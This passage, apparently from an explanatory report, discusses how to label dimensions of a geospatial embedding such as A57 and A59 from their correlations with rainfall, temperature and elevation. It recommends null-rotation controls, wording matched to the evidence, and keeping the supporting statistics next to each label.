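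The rotated versions show how strong each variable's best correlation would be if the axes were arbitrary, and how many dimensions would pass the dictionary's threshold of 0.5. This count would replace the earlier rough estimate of 34, which matched Rahman's result but relied on guesses about the number of directions and concepts. If the rotated versions also gave about 34, A57 could still be associated with rainfall, but there would be no reason to think training had reserved it for rainfall. The tests for selectivity, sufficiency and constancy should use the same control, because some arbitrary axes will score fairly well on those too.

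### Wording that fits the evidence

Careful wording can keep a label from implying more than the tests support.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| A national correlation | "Across the United States, A57 tends to be higher in wetter places (ρ = 0.78)." |
| A correlation stronger than those of null maps | "A57 matches rainfall better than an unrelated map of similar smoothness would." |
| Partial correlations with several variables | "A57 increases from high, dry land with few plants to low, wet, leafy land." |
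| High local loadings and a national correlation | "A59 varies strongly within Great Plains neighbourhoods. Nationally, it is associated with temperature." |
| A label in a language model's instructions | "A57 is a rough indicator of rainfall in the United States. Use the precipitation value if available." |

The last example would replace the instruction that higher values of A57 "indicate wetter climates". It limits the claim to the region where Rahman measured the correlation and gives priority to the better source of information.

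### The case for keeping labels as shorthand

Labels avoid repeating a dimension's full definition every time it appears. When Rahman and colleagues write that temperature dimensions dominate a region, the phrase is shorthand for a long statement about loadings and local variance. "Temperature dimension" is also easier to remember than A59.

Labels also help researchers form ideas they can test. If A40 is unusually high over a city, a researcher who sees the label "daytime surface temperature" might check whether the city is a heat island. The idea may be wrong, but the researcher would be unlikely to think of it if the dimension had only a number. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues similarly regard their own labels as approximations that depend on the task.

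Shorthand works among people who know the definition. It becomes risky when a label is copied into a table, a software tool or a prompt without its qualifications, as happened with A57. The simplest safeguard is to keep A57 as the dimension's name and store the evidence next to it: "precipitation 0.78, leaf area 0.76, dew point 0.74, elevation −0.70; United States, 2017–2023". Readers can then see that the value for precipitation is only slightly higher than the value for leaf area.
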